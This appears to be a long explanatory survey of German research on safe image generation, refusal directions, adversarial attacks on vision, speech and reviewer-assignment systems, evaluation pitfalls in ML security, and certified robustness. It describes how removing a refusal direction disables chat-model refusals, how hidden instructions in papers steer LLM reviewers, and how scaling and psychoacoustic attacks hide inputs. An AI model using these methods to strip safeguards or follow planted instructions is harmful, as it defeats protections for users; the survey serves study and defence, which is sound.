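To test the method, the team built a set of 4,703 prompts called Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P. They found the prompts by searching for 26 terms, such as "bullying" and "vandalism", on Lexica, a website that collects what people type into Stable Diffusion. Only 1.5% of the prompts contain toxic language, and a prompt's toxicity was only weakly correlated (0.22) with how often its images were inappropriate. Blocking bad words in prompts would therefore miss most of the inappropriate images.

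The researchers generated ten pictures per prompt and counted a picture as inappropriate if either of two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, flagged it. NudeNet checks for exposed genitalia. The group introduced Q16 in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022). The name refers to a questionnaire for documenting data sets, whose sixteenth question is about offensive or threatening content.

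Q16 also relies on the representations of an existing model, OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP embeds pictures and sentences in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". The researchers trained two points in this space, one for inappropriate pictures and one for the rest, and Q16 assigns each picture to the nearer point.

The training examples came from *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018), a psychological research collection of 2,941 photographs that 2,716 people rated for moral wrongness and other qualities. Q16 sorted these photographs with 96% accuracy, and 60 training pictures were enough for more than 90%. These figures cover only the 962 pictures with clearly bad ratings and the 712 with clearly good ones, not the 1,267 in between, which are the hard cases.

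The Darmstadt team had first used Q16 on the ImageNet photograph collection, where it flagged 40,501 of 1.3 million pictures. These included swastikas and a bathtub stained with blood, but also hundreds of gas masks and spiders. In the OpenImages collection, it found a photograph of American soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib prison. People had labelled that picture "person" and "clothing", but no one had removed it. Schramowski and colleagues recommend that people check what Q16 finds rather than delete pictures automatically.

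The next table shows the results on I2P for the four suggested settings of Safe Latent Diffusion.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Inappropriate pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | – | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.8 |

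The team looked for prompts whose pictures resembled the 26 search terms, so the 39% does not represent the rate for ordinary users. The 9% is probably too high, because the researchers estimated Q16's false-alarm rate at about the same level. If the classifiers caught every bad picture and wrongly flagged 9% of the others, the true share would be about 33% without the safety term and close to zero at the maximum setting.

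Q16 is not a fully independent check, however, because the steering also partly depends on CLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version tested, processes prompts with CLIP's text encoder. Unpleasant content that CLIP represents poorly could therefore escape both the steering and Q16. NudeNet doesn't share this weakness, and the share of pictures flagged in the sexual category fell from 35% to 6%, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result.

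Negative prompting, a simpler method that already existed, replaces the estimate without a prompt with the estimate for the unwanted text. It reduced the rate to 18%, about as much as Safe Latent Diffusion's medium setting. Safe Latent Diffusion did clearly better only at its two stronger settings, but it also usually leaves more of the original picture intact.

FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real photographs, and lower is better. It got worse with every stronger setting, but when people compared pairs of pictures, about 63% of judgements rated the steered picture at least as good as the original. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that users slightly preferred steered pictures, but the 63% includes judgements of "no difference", and if those made up 26% of the total, the rest would be evenly split. The judgements still give little sign that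 the safety term spoils harmless pictures.

The team also found that the model produced nudity when prompts didn't ask for it. They typed the name of each of 50 countries followed by "body". On average, 35% of the pictures contained explicit nudity, but for Japan it was more than 75%. The pattern came from the training data, where 90% of the pictures closest to "japanese body" were explicit. The strong setting lowered the figure for Japan to 12% and the average to about 9%. The ranking of countries stayed partly the same, so steering reduced the effect of the skewed data but didn't remove it.

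### From learned norms to written rules

Q16 only classifies pictures as inappropriate or not, and users cannot make exceptions, such as allowing nudity on a medical website. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) let users set the rules in a written policy. LlavaGuard is a pair of models, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, that take a picture and the policy and return a rating, a category and a short reason. The standard policy has nine categories, including self-harm, animal cruelty and disasters, and lists what pictures may and may not show in each. A user whose site operates in a country where cannabis is legal can move cannabis from the prohibited list to the permitted one.

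Existing vision-language models could describe the pictures well but largely ignored changes to the policy. The Darmstadt team therefore trained LlavaGuard on policy exceptions. To make these, they rewrote the policy so that the rule a picture broke no longer applied, and changed the correct answer from unsafe to safe. Their data set has 5,466 examples, 3,242 with the standard policy and the rest with altered ones.

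Helff and colleagues score how well a model follows the policy by taking the harmonic mean of its accuracy on safe and unsafe pictures and the share of exceptions it gets right. High accuracy therefore can't make up for ignoring the policy. A model with 90% accuracy that gets only 20% of the exceptions right scores 33%, far below the ordinary average of 55%. They report that LlavaGuard beat both general models and other safety classifiers on accuracy and on following changed policies.

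LlavaGuard's written reasons are weak evidence of how it reached its ratings. The team trained it on reasons that a model wrote after being given the correct rating and category. LlavaGuard also produces its rating first and its reason last, so the reason can't have influenced the rating. The reason may still help a human moderator check the decision.

### Directions for refusal and other traits

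Schramowski and Turan's team took the idea of a meaningful direction from earlier research that had found a gender direction in word embeddings. The idea has since become common in research on chat models. The best-known example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the activations of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Removing this direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

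Arditi and colleagues changed the model that was producing the text and saw its behaviour change. This is stronger evidence than the Darmstadt team had for BERT. A correlation with human answers shows that a score can be read from a direction in BERT's embeddings, but not that BERT uses that direction for anything. In the GPT-2 experiment, BERT worked as an outside filter, and GPT-2's own representations did not change. Safe Latent Diffusion is closer to the work of Arditi and colleagues because it also intervenes in the computation that produces the output.

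Chen, Arditi and colleagues extended the approach to traits such as flattery and making things up in *Persona Vectors* (2025). But a single direction may be too simple a description, since Wollschläger and colleagues at TU Munich reported in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) that several independent directions can control refusal.

The Darmstadt group has also moved on from principal components. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025), Härle, Friedrich and colleagues trained a second network to translate a language model's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. They used labelled examples to tie chosen entries to concepts such as toxicity. A user can then read an entry to detect its concept, or change it to steer the text. Unlike the original moral direction, this method requires labels, but it makes the intended meaning of each number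 clearer.

### Whose sense of right and wrong?

Q16's standard of what is inappropriate comes from a fairly narrow group. According to the Darmstadt team, the 476 people who collected the photographs were mainly from the United States, with 10% from India, and the rating studies also took place in the United States. This affects other work, because the makers of LAION-5B, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion, used Q16 to mark inappropriate pictures in it. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest recording where raters disagree. LlavaGuard partly addresses it by relabelling many of the same photographs according to the written policy. People elsewhere can change that policy, but they can't so easily change how the model interprets words such as "humiliation".

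Another difficulty is that results can vary by language. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth, Schramowski, Kersting and colleagues (2022) computed the moral direction in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. In a model trained on many languages, it correlated fairly well with the earlier human answers, from 0.74 for Czech to 0.86 for English and Chinese.

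The model looked worse on film subtitles. It scored "Pure poison" at −0.69 but the German original, "Pures Gift", at 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. "I'll strangle you!" got −0.62 in English and 0.90 in German. Sentences with the Czech word for a crowbar scored very high, for no obvious reason. These are errors rather than cultural differences, though not typical ones, because the team had searched for the largest disagreements.

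Hämmerl and colleagues also compared the models with people's answers to a standard questionnaire on moral values in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. None of the models reproduced the human pattern in any of these countries. Training a model on translated sentence pairs makes its scores agree better across languages by pulling them all towards English. Making scores consistent across languages may therefore conflict with representing each culture faithfully.

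### Should a program score morality at all?

A score like this reflects what people have written, which is a poor guide to what is right. Books describe murder far more often than harmless acts such as filing a tax return, and a society that approved of slavery would have produced texts that approve of it. Schramowski and colleagues also write that language models do not show what is actually right or wrong and that nobody should use them for moral advice. They present the direction as a description of norms in the training data.

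In 2021 other researchers released Delphi, a model trained to judge everyday situations. According to Hämmerl and colleagues, Talat and colleagues objected that a program which produces moral judgements inevitably creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend. The objection also applies to the Darmstadt work when the score is used as a filter, because a program that removes every sentence scoring below zero enforces a norm, even if it comes with a warning against using it for advice.

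The best reply is that every filter does this, including a list of banned words, and that a company offering an image generator to children has to draw a line somewhere. This is a convincing defence of filters in general, but a less convincing one of this filter, because people can read and argue about a list of banned words but not a direction in an embedding on which eating meat scores about as badly as stealing. The text-based methods are better on this point, since the unsafe concept in Safe Latent Diffusion is a sentence that anyone can edit, and LlavaGuard's policy is longer and more precise. In the later Darmstadt work, people write the norms and the model applies them, which is in effect a concession to part of the criticism.

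### Switching the guidance off

Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can leave out the safety term or reverse its sign. Schramowski and colleagues warn that reversing it would make the method generate mainly inappropriate pictures. Stable Diffusion already came with a filter that withholds such pictures, but the team found that Lexica apparently ran the model without it. Refusal directions have the same weakness, since someone who has calculated one can use the result to remove it.

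Safe Latent Diffusion therefore cannot stop a user who has the model's weights and wants violent pictures. It can protect people who never asked for them, such as someone who types a harmless prompt about Japan. It can also protect the customers of a website that keeps the guidance on.

Developers could instead remove the unwanted pictures before training, and users can't undo that with a single setting. The Darmstadt team advises against removing all of them, because the safety term works only if the model has learned what to avoid. But this advice makes sense only if somebody keeps the safety term switched on. For a model whose weights anyone can download, filtering the training data protects more people, even if it makes later steering less precise. The two methods also work together. Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers had filtered out sexual content, but the model still produced some of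 the skewed nude pictures. Adding the safety term reduced them further than either method did alone.

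## How does machine learning fail in real security systems, and which published results hold up?

A model in everyday use is part of a larger program. Other code prepares its input, and a person or another program acts on its output. Computer security researchers in Braunschweig, Berlin and Bochum look for weak points in all of these steps, including those that involve no machine learning. They have also checked their own field's publications and found that many detectors would perform worse in use than in their published evaluations.

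### Pictures that change when they shrink

Most image classifiers accept pictures of only one size. VGG19, a standard network, takes 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to shrink a typical photograph first. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps single pixels at regular intervals and discards the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels the software keeps can change only those. A person may then still see a cat in the large picture, while the classifier receives a small picture of a dog.

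Xiao and colleagues introduced this attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) and used it to make commercial image services, including Microsoft's and Baidu's, misclassify pictures. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why it is possible. The attacker starts with a source picture $S$ and a target picture $T$, and a program searches for the smallest change $\Delta$ that turns one into the other on shrinking:

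$$\min \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

The smallest possible $\Delta$ depends on how many of the original pixels affect the scaled picture. If scaling shrinks the picture by a factor of $\beta$ in each direction and computes each new pixel from a block $\sigma$ pixels wide, at most $\sigma^2/\beta^2$ of the original pixels affect the result. Nearest-neighbour scaling has a $\sigma$ of 1, so if the picture shrinks by a factor of four in each direction, the attacker can control the result by changing one pixel in sixteen. With a wider block, the attacker has to change more pixels, and eventually the dog becomes visible in the large picture too.

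The Braunschweig team tested this on 600 photographs with three common software libraries. The small picture almost always passed as the target, but the test was lenient, because the classifier's five best guesses for the two pictures only had to overlap. The team then asked 36 people what they saw in the large pictures. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most people missed the manipulation once the large picture was more than five times the size of the small one. With two of Pillow's methods they always noticed it, because Pillow widens the block of pixels as the picture gets larger.

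Making the classifier more robust wouldn't help, since it receives an ordinary picture of a dog. The flaw is easier to repair than most in this field. Developers can switch to a scaling method that averages all the pixels. Or, before scaling, they can replace each pixel that will be kept with the median of the pixels around it, so that an attacker would have to change about half the pixels in every neighbourhood. Quiring and colleagues report that this filter also stopped attackers who knew about it, though it slowed processing. They could analyse the problem fully because scaling is a short, fixed calculation, unlike a network with millions of weights.

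Detection is another option. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that they could reliably recognise pictures manipulated as a whole, even when the attacker adapted to the detector. The practical danger is less certain, since Konrad Rieck said in a 2020 TU Braunschweig press release that nobody had yet reported a real attack.

### Commands hidden in sound

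A loud tone makes quieter tones of similar pitch inaudible. MP3 software uses this to save space, by dropping sounds that listeners would not hear. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the same model of hearing to add sound. Lea Schönherr, now at CISPA, was then at Ruhr University Bochum. The attack has three steps:

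1. The attacker chooses a sentence that the speech recogniser should write down, and a program finds where in an existing recording the sounds of that sentence fit best.
2. Using the recogniser's weights, the program calculates how to change the recording so that the output moves towards the chosen sentence.
3. It scales down each change according to how audible it would be at that pitch and moment, then returns to step 2, typically for up to 500 rounds.

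The attack targeted Kaldi, a widely used open speech recogniser, which the team trained on readings from the *Wall Street Journal*. In one case, Kaldi transcribed a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you". A ten-second recording took less than two minutes to prepare.

The team tested the attack on 100 random pairs of recording and sentence at each of several settings, counting only perfect transcriptions as successes. The success rate ranged from 91%, for music with no changes allowed above the estimated hearing threshold, to 98%, at a setting that let changes exceed that threshold by up to 40 decibels.

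People did not understand the hidden commands at any setting. When 22 listeners typed what they heard, they got 12.6% of the words wrong in both the original and the manipulated recordings, and nobody wrote down a command. In a separate test, 27 listeners compared each version with the original and usually rated the manipulated one as worse. The attack therefore hides the command better than it hides the distortion, though a victim who has never heard the original would have little reason to be suspicious.

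The threat model favours the attacker, who has white-box access and feeds the file directly into the recogniser, so no loudspeaker, room or microphone alters the signal. The Bochum team found signs of Kaldi in the software of an Amazon Echo but did not attack one. As a defence, the team tried compressing the manipulated files to MP3, which garbled the command but did not restore the original sentence. *Disappeared Command* (2022) builds on the same model of hearing and aims for an attack that works over the air.

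### Steering a paper to chosen reviewers

Large scientific conferences use software to assign papers to reviewers by comparing each submission's text with what each reviewer has published. Thorsten Eisenhofer, who is also at CISPA now, and his colleagues attacked this comparison in *No more reviewer #2* (2023). In the attack, an author adjusts the wording of a paper so that the software matches it with a different reviewer. For example, an author might add vocabulary from cryptographic proofs to a paper on password managers to get it to a friendly cryptographer. As with the scaling attack, the altered paper has to look normal to a person, because reviewers will read it.

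Many conferences also let reviewers bid for papers, which gives dishonest reviewers a simpler way to get the papers they want. *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (2021) reports that a reviewer can often get assigned a friend's paper by bidding high on it, even if it is outside their field. The paper proposes using bids to train a model of each reviewer's interests, so that a single odd bid counts for less.

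Language models now write some peer reviews, and some authors have hidden instructions in their submissions telling the model to praise the paper. This is indirect prompt injection, and most conferences reject a paper if they find it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a manipulation that breaks no current rule. Having a language model rewrite the paper once, with no hidden text, raises the AI reviewers' scores.

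### Ten ways to overestimate a detector

Researchers can show that an attack is possible with a few working examples, but a claim that a detector works is much harder to support because it covers all the programs, e-mails or network traffic the detector will meet. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2022) examined how well researchers support such claims. The team, which included Rieck and came from Berlin, Braunschweig, Karlsruhe and London, listed ten common mistakes and looked for them in 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences between 2011 and 2020.

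| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers with the pitfall throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't resemble what the system will meet in use | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Some examples have the wrong label, such as harmless programs marked as malware | 10% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as test data or files from a later date | 57% |
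| Spurious correlations | The model relies on accidental cues | 20% |
| Biased parameters | Researchers tune the settings on the test data | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers don't compare the system with suitable alternatives, such as a simpler method | 20% |
| Inappropriate measures | The chosen score hides errors that matter in use | 33% |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers forget how rare attacks are when they interpret the score | 10% |
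| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in the laboratory and don't discuss practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |

Many other papers had a pitfall in only part of their experiments. Counting these papers, sampling bias affected 90% and data snooping 73%. Unsuitable measures, laboratory-only tests and unsuitable threat models each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, and the papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases.

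Two members of the team read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. When in doubt, they decided in the paper's favour. Their agreement before discussion was 0.83, on a scale where values above 0.8 count as reliable.

### What the mistakes do to the results

A list of mistakes doesn't show how much they matter, so Arp and colleagues repeated experiments from four areas of security research.

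Collections of Android apps tend to combine harmless apps from Google's own store with malicious ones from Chinese stores. The researchers tested two malware detectors on such a mixture, and then on apps from Google's store only. The better detector, DREBIN, missed 3.6% of the malware in the first test and 15.4% in the second. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app had been the web address of Google's store. DREBIN's accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten out of every eleven apps were harmless, and even a program that approved every app would have scored 91%.

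VulDeePecker is a neural network for finding security flaws in source code. On the same data and at the same rate of false alarms, a much simpler statistical method with about one eighteenth as many parameters found 96% of the flaws, while VulDeePecker found 82%. Part of the problem was that VulDeePecker replaced numbers with placeholders and cut each piece of code to 50 tokens, which in some cases removed the information needed to tell whether the flaw was there.

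Some programs try to identify programmers by their coding style. Researchers often test them on entries to a Google programming contest, where contestants paste the same personal template into each entry, including parts they never use. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%, because the methods had learned to rely on it. When retrained without that code, they learned something closer to coding style, and their accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level.

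The last experiment tested Kitsune, a system of 13 small neural networks that looks for intruders in network traffic. The recorded attack was so conspicuous that counting packets in ten-second windows worked better. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, counting caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. Arp and colleagues argue that a test which counting can pass gives no reason to build 13 networks. They don't claim that counting would catch a real intruder.

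### One attack in ten thousand events

The base-rate fallacy was fully present in only three of the 30 papers, but 77% of the authors who later answered a survey said it was frequent in the field. Suppose a company's network handles a million events a day, and one in 10,000 is malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false alarms a day.

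| | Events per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

The company gets about 101 false alarms for every true one. If $p$ is the share of malicious events, $s$ the share of them that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless events that it flags, then the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 1\%.$$

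Checking these alarms at five minutes each would take more than a hundred full-time workers. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless events, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, a result that would look excellent in a paper.

For rare attacks, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. Given 100 attacks among a million harmless events, a detector that caught 80% of the attacks and flagged 0.01% of the harmless events would raise 80 true alarms and 100 false ones, which two or three people could check. A buyer can't tell from an AUC, such as the 0.99 that TaskTracker reached for prompt injection, whether a detector would raise too many false alarms, because AUC doesn't depend on how rare the attacks are. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall, and discussing false alarms in relation to how common harmless events are.

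### The same check for language models

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) repeated the exercise for security research that uses or tests language models. The team was mostly German, with CISPA and the Max Planck Institute in Bochum listed first, and included Arp, Quiring, Eisenhofer and Schönherr. Fifteen researchers looked for nine pitfalls in all 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that they judged relevant at eight leading conferences on security and software engineering.

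| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected, of 72 | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Researchers train on web data without checking for planted material | 20 | 0 |
| Inaccurate labels | A language model labels the data and nobody checks it | 15 | 9 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data in training | 47 | 10 |
| Model collapse | A model learns from other models' output, which can make it worse | at least 10 | 0 |
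| Spurious correlations | The model relies on accidental cues | 22 | 2 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long and the software cuts it off | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Researchers use one fixed or vague prompt, although wording affects the result | 23 | 5 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Researchers test one model and draw conclusions about others | 34 | 5 |
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't say exactly which version of a model it used | 62 | 0 |

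Every paper had at least one pitfall in all or part of its work. The papers discussed 15.7% of all the pitfalls found, including those the reviewers considered only likely. This percentage is a share of pitfalls, so it doesn't show how many papers discussed their weaknesses.

The most common pitfall is model ambiguity, where a paper doesn't specify exactly which model it used. Evertz and colleagues tested its effect by repeating a published method for detecting hate speech whose paper named the model only as "GPT-4". A version from June 2023 found 82% of the hateful posts, and one from January 2024 found 41%. The newer version applied a stricter definition of hate, so it also wrongly flagged fewer posts.

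Versions of open models differ too, because people often round the weights to save memory. In one test, Evertz and colleagues tried to make models reveal a secret key. The attacks worked on CodeLlama 18% of the time with its original weights and 70% with the most heavily rounded ones. The researchers suggest that heavy rounding makes models more vulnerable, but in the same software the success rate on Llama 2 fell from 6% to 2%. The safer conclusion is that a success rate means little unless the paper names the exact version of the model. Errors can also come from how researchers decide whether an attack on a chat model has succeeded.

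Cutting off the input can make it impossible for a model to find a flaw in code, because the flawed line may be in the part that was removed. About half of the functions with known flaws in three standard data sets were longer than 512 tokens, and eight of the 15 papers on finding such flaws used at least one model limited to 512 tokens.

### What the criticised authors can reply

Some of the pitfalls are hard or impossible to avoid. Companies don't publish recordings of attacks on their networks, and researchers can't infect strangers' phones with malware to run a realistic test. Outsiders also can't check what OpenAI trained its models on. Both teams of critics accept this and mainly ask authors to state such limits.

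Authors can also object that a pitfall doesn't make a conclusion false. A missing version number, for example, makes a result hard to repeat but not necessarily wrong. Arp and colleagues measured the pitfalls' effects in only four areas, all of which they had published in themselves, and they chose the 30 papers as prominent examples rather than at random. Evertz and colleagues call the effects in their own case studies lower bounds, but a few selected cases can't establish a minimum for other papers.

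The objection is strongest for data leakage. Of the 47 papers marked as affected, 27 were only "likely" cases, mostly because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. Evertz and colleagues showed that leakage can inflate scores. Adding a fifth of the test data to a small model's training raised its score by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when they tested seven existing models for leakage of one well-known data set, they found none. No model could complete any of 100 functions or 100 programmers' notes when given the first half. This suggests that "likely" was too strong a word for some of the 27, although the test can't rule out leakage entirely, because a model can benefit from text that it can't recite.

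The later study also involved more judgement. Its reviewers' agreement averaged 0.55, usually considered moderate, so an author who disputes a particular verdict may well be right. The agreement measure differs slightly from the one Arp and colleagues used.

Papers should still disclose known problems, and many of the criticised authors seem to agree. Arp and colleagues wrote to 135 authors from the 30 papers, and 49 replied, representing 13 papers. All 49 accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and on average they named 2.8. However, authors who felt unfairly treated may have been less likely to answer.

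### Has practice changed?

The 72 papers on language models all appeared after Arp and colleagues published their warning, but they were not visibly more open about their weaknesses. The share of pitfalls discussed was 22% in the older papers and 15.7% in the newer ones. Most of that difference comes from model ambiguity, a pitfall that none of the newer papers discussed and that has no counterpart on the older list. Without it, the newer figure is about 21%.

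Of the 49 authors who replied, 48 said the study helped to raise awareness. The team also published a shorter version for a wider audience, *Taking the Red Pill* (2023). Some of the remedies take little effort. Shen and colleagues, for example, named the versions of GPT-3.5 in their jailbreak study and checked their LLM judge by hand. In the newer papers, authors were most open about labels made by language models, discussing them in nine of 15 cases.

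The two reviews cover different kinds of research and use different lists, so they can't show a trend. To show one, the same reviewers would have to apply one list to papers from before and after 2022. Until someone does, a reader has to check each detector's paper, starting with where the harmless examples came from and how many false alarms the detector would raise on an ordinary day.

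## Can a model's resistance to attack be proved?

A failed attack on a model shows only that this particular attack didn't work. Many defences for image classifiers survived their inventors' own tests, but other people later broke them. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks can only give an upper bound on a model's robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

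A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a stated size alters the model's answer. (The certificates that testing companies issue for products are something else.) For a classifier $g$, an input $x$ and a radius $R$, the guarantee is

$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| < R.$$

It covers every attack that stays within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

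One way to get such a proof is to calculate, layer by layer, how every permitted change could affect the network. This quickly becomes too much to compute. In 2019, exact methods of this kind could handle only moderately large networks, with about 100,000 activations.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it guarantees. The method turns any classifier into a new, "smoothed" one:

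1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh random noise to each. The noise in every pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Suppose a model classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph as "cat". If an attacker changes the photograph slightly, all the copies shift in one direction. The proof has to show how far they can shift before "cat" might lose its majority.

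All that is known about the original classifier is that it calls 90% of the noisy copies "cat", so the proof assumes the worst case. In that case, all the noisy pictures it doesn't call "cat" lie in the direction the attacker is moving, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Then only the position along that direction matters, and the noise along it follows a bell curve. The boundary is far enough out that 90% of the curve lies on the "cat" side. As long as the centre of the cloud has not reached the boundary, more than half of the copies are still classified as "cat".

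For a majority share of at least $p$, the distance to the boundary is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve to the point with a share $p$ of the curve below it. For $p = 0.9$ this is 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If the share were 0.99, the radius would be 1.16.

Each distance is the square root of the sum of all squared changes in brightness, which is measured from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker could change a single colour value by 163 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or 100 values by 16 steps each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, the change would be less than half a step per value. The noise is much larger, typically 128 steps per value.

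Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a real network. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a cautious lower estimate of $p$, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting certificate was wrong. Even if every copy got the same label, this estimate would be just below 1, so the radius could not exceed about 3.8 times $\sigma$.

They trained the original classifier on noisy pictures so that it could classify them, then tested the method on 500 photographs from ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the smoothed classifier gets right and for which the method guarantees the radius.

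| Radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii, but it also hides more of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes even without an attack.

### A few changed links

Stephan Günnemann's group at TU Munich studies graphs, which are networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other or people who are friends. A graph neural network classifies an item from its own features and those of its neighbours. For example, it might predict a paper's topic from the words in its abstract and in the abstracts of linked papers. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for one paper by altering others.

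Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, showed that a few small changes to a graph can make a neural network misclassify an item in it. Their program, Nettack, trains a simplified version of the network, tries every permitted change of one link or one word, keeps the most damaging change, and repeats the search. To keep the changes inconspicuous, it preserves the overall distribution of links per item and adds only words that often appear alongside those already in the abstract. The researchers then trained the real network on the altered graph and checked whether it still classified the target correctly.

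| Attack | Cora (papers) | Citeseer (papers) | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links to items of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, changing only five neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Nettack, changing the target directly | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The figures are the share of targets that a standard graph network got right. Nettack could make as many changes as the target had links, plus two. A paper in the Cora collection has about six links, so the limit was typically about eight changes, which is a lot for one paper even though the collection has 7,981 links. Nettack often needed fewer, and around three were enough to make the simplified network misclassify the target. A direct attack still did considerable damage when Nettack had access to only the 10% of the graph closest to the target.

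### Noise for links

Bell-curve noise can't be added to a network's links, because each link either exists or doesn't. The natural substitute is to flip entries at random, deleting some links and creating others. But most possible links in a real network don't exist, so random flips mostly create links. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, calculated that flipping 1% of the entries in Cora would give every paper about 28 random links on top of its six real ones. A much lower rate would preserve the network, but it would hardly ever delete a real link and would provide almost no guarantee against attack.

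They solved this by using two rates, a high one for deleting links and a very low one for adding them. In one experiment, they deleted each existing link with a probability of 40% and created each missing one with a probability of 0.002%. On Cora this removes about 3,200 links and adds about 80.

The simplest case, with no added links, can be worked out by hand. Suppose the smoothing deletes each link with probability 0.8, and the model labels a certain paper "biology" in 90% of the thinned-out networks.

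If an attacker adds $r$ links, the smoothing deletes all of them with probability $0.8^r$. The remaining links are then the same as they would have been without the attack, so "biology" gets at least $0.9 \times 0.8^r$ of the votes. That is 58% for two added links but only 46% for three, so the certificate covers two added links.

If the attacker instead removes $r$ real links, the smoothing would have deleted all of them anyway with probability $0.8^r$. At worst, all the votes against "biology" came from those cases, so its share of the votes is at least $1 - 0.1/0.8^r$, which stays above half for up to seven removed links.

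Smoothing that also adds links creates more cases to consider. Bojchevski and colleagues sorted these cases into a few groups, and the number of groups depends on the radius, not on the size of the network. For ImageNet pictures, this cut the final calculation from four days to 2.5 milliseconds without changing the result.

They also certified resistance to changes in the words of the abstracts, which, like links, are stored as yes-or-no values. The table shows how many changed words the certificate covered for the average paper in Cora.

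| Smoothing | Deleted words covered | Added words covered |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes and adds at the same rate, 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Deletes 60%, adds 1% | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| Deletes 80%, adds 1% | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| Deletes 80%, adds none | 18.7 | 2.1 |

When Bojchevski and colleagues varied the rates for words, accuracy on unaltered data differed by at most two percentage points. Links were harder to certify than words, and added links were the hardest, because a few links to papers on another topic can easily outweigh a paper's six real ones. They concluded that none of the three graph networks they tested was really robust.

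A certificate for deletions can also protect against false links that someone has already added to the network. Deleting those links would restore the clean network, so a certificate that covers at least that many deletions guarantees that the model gives the same answer as it would on the clean network.

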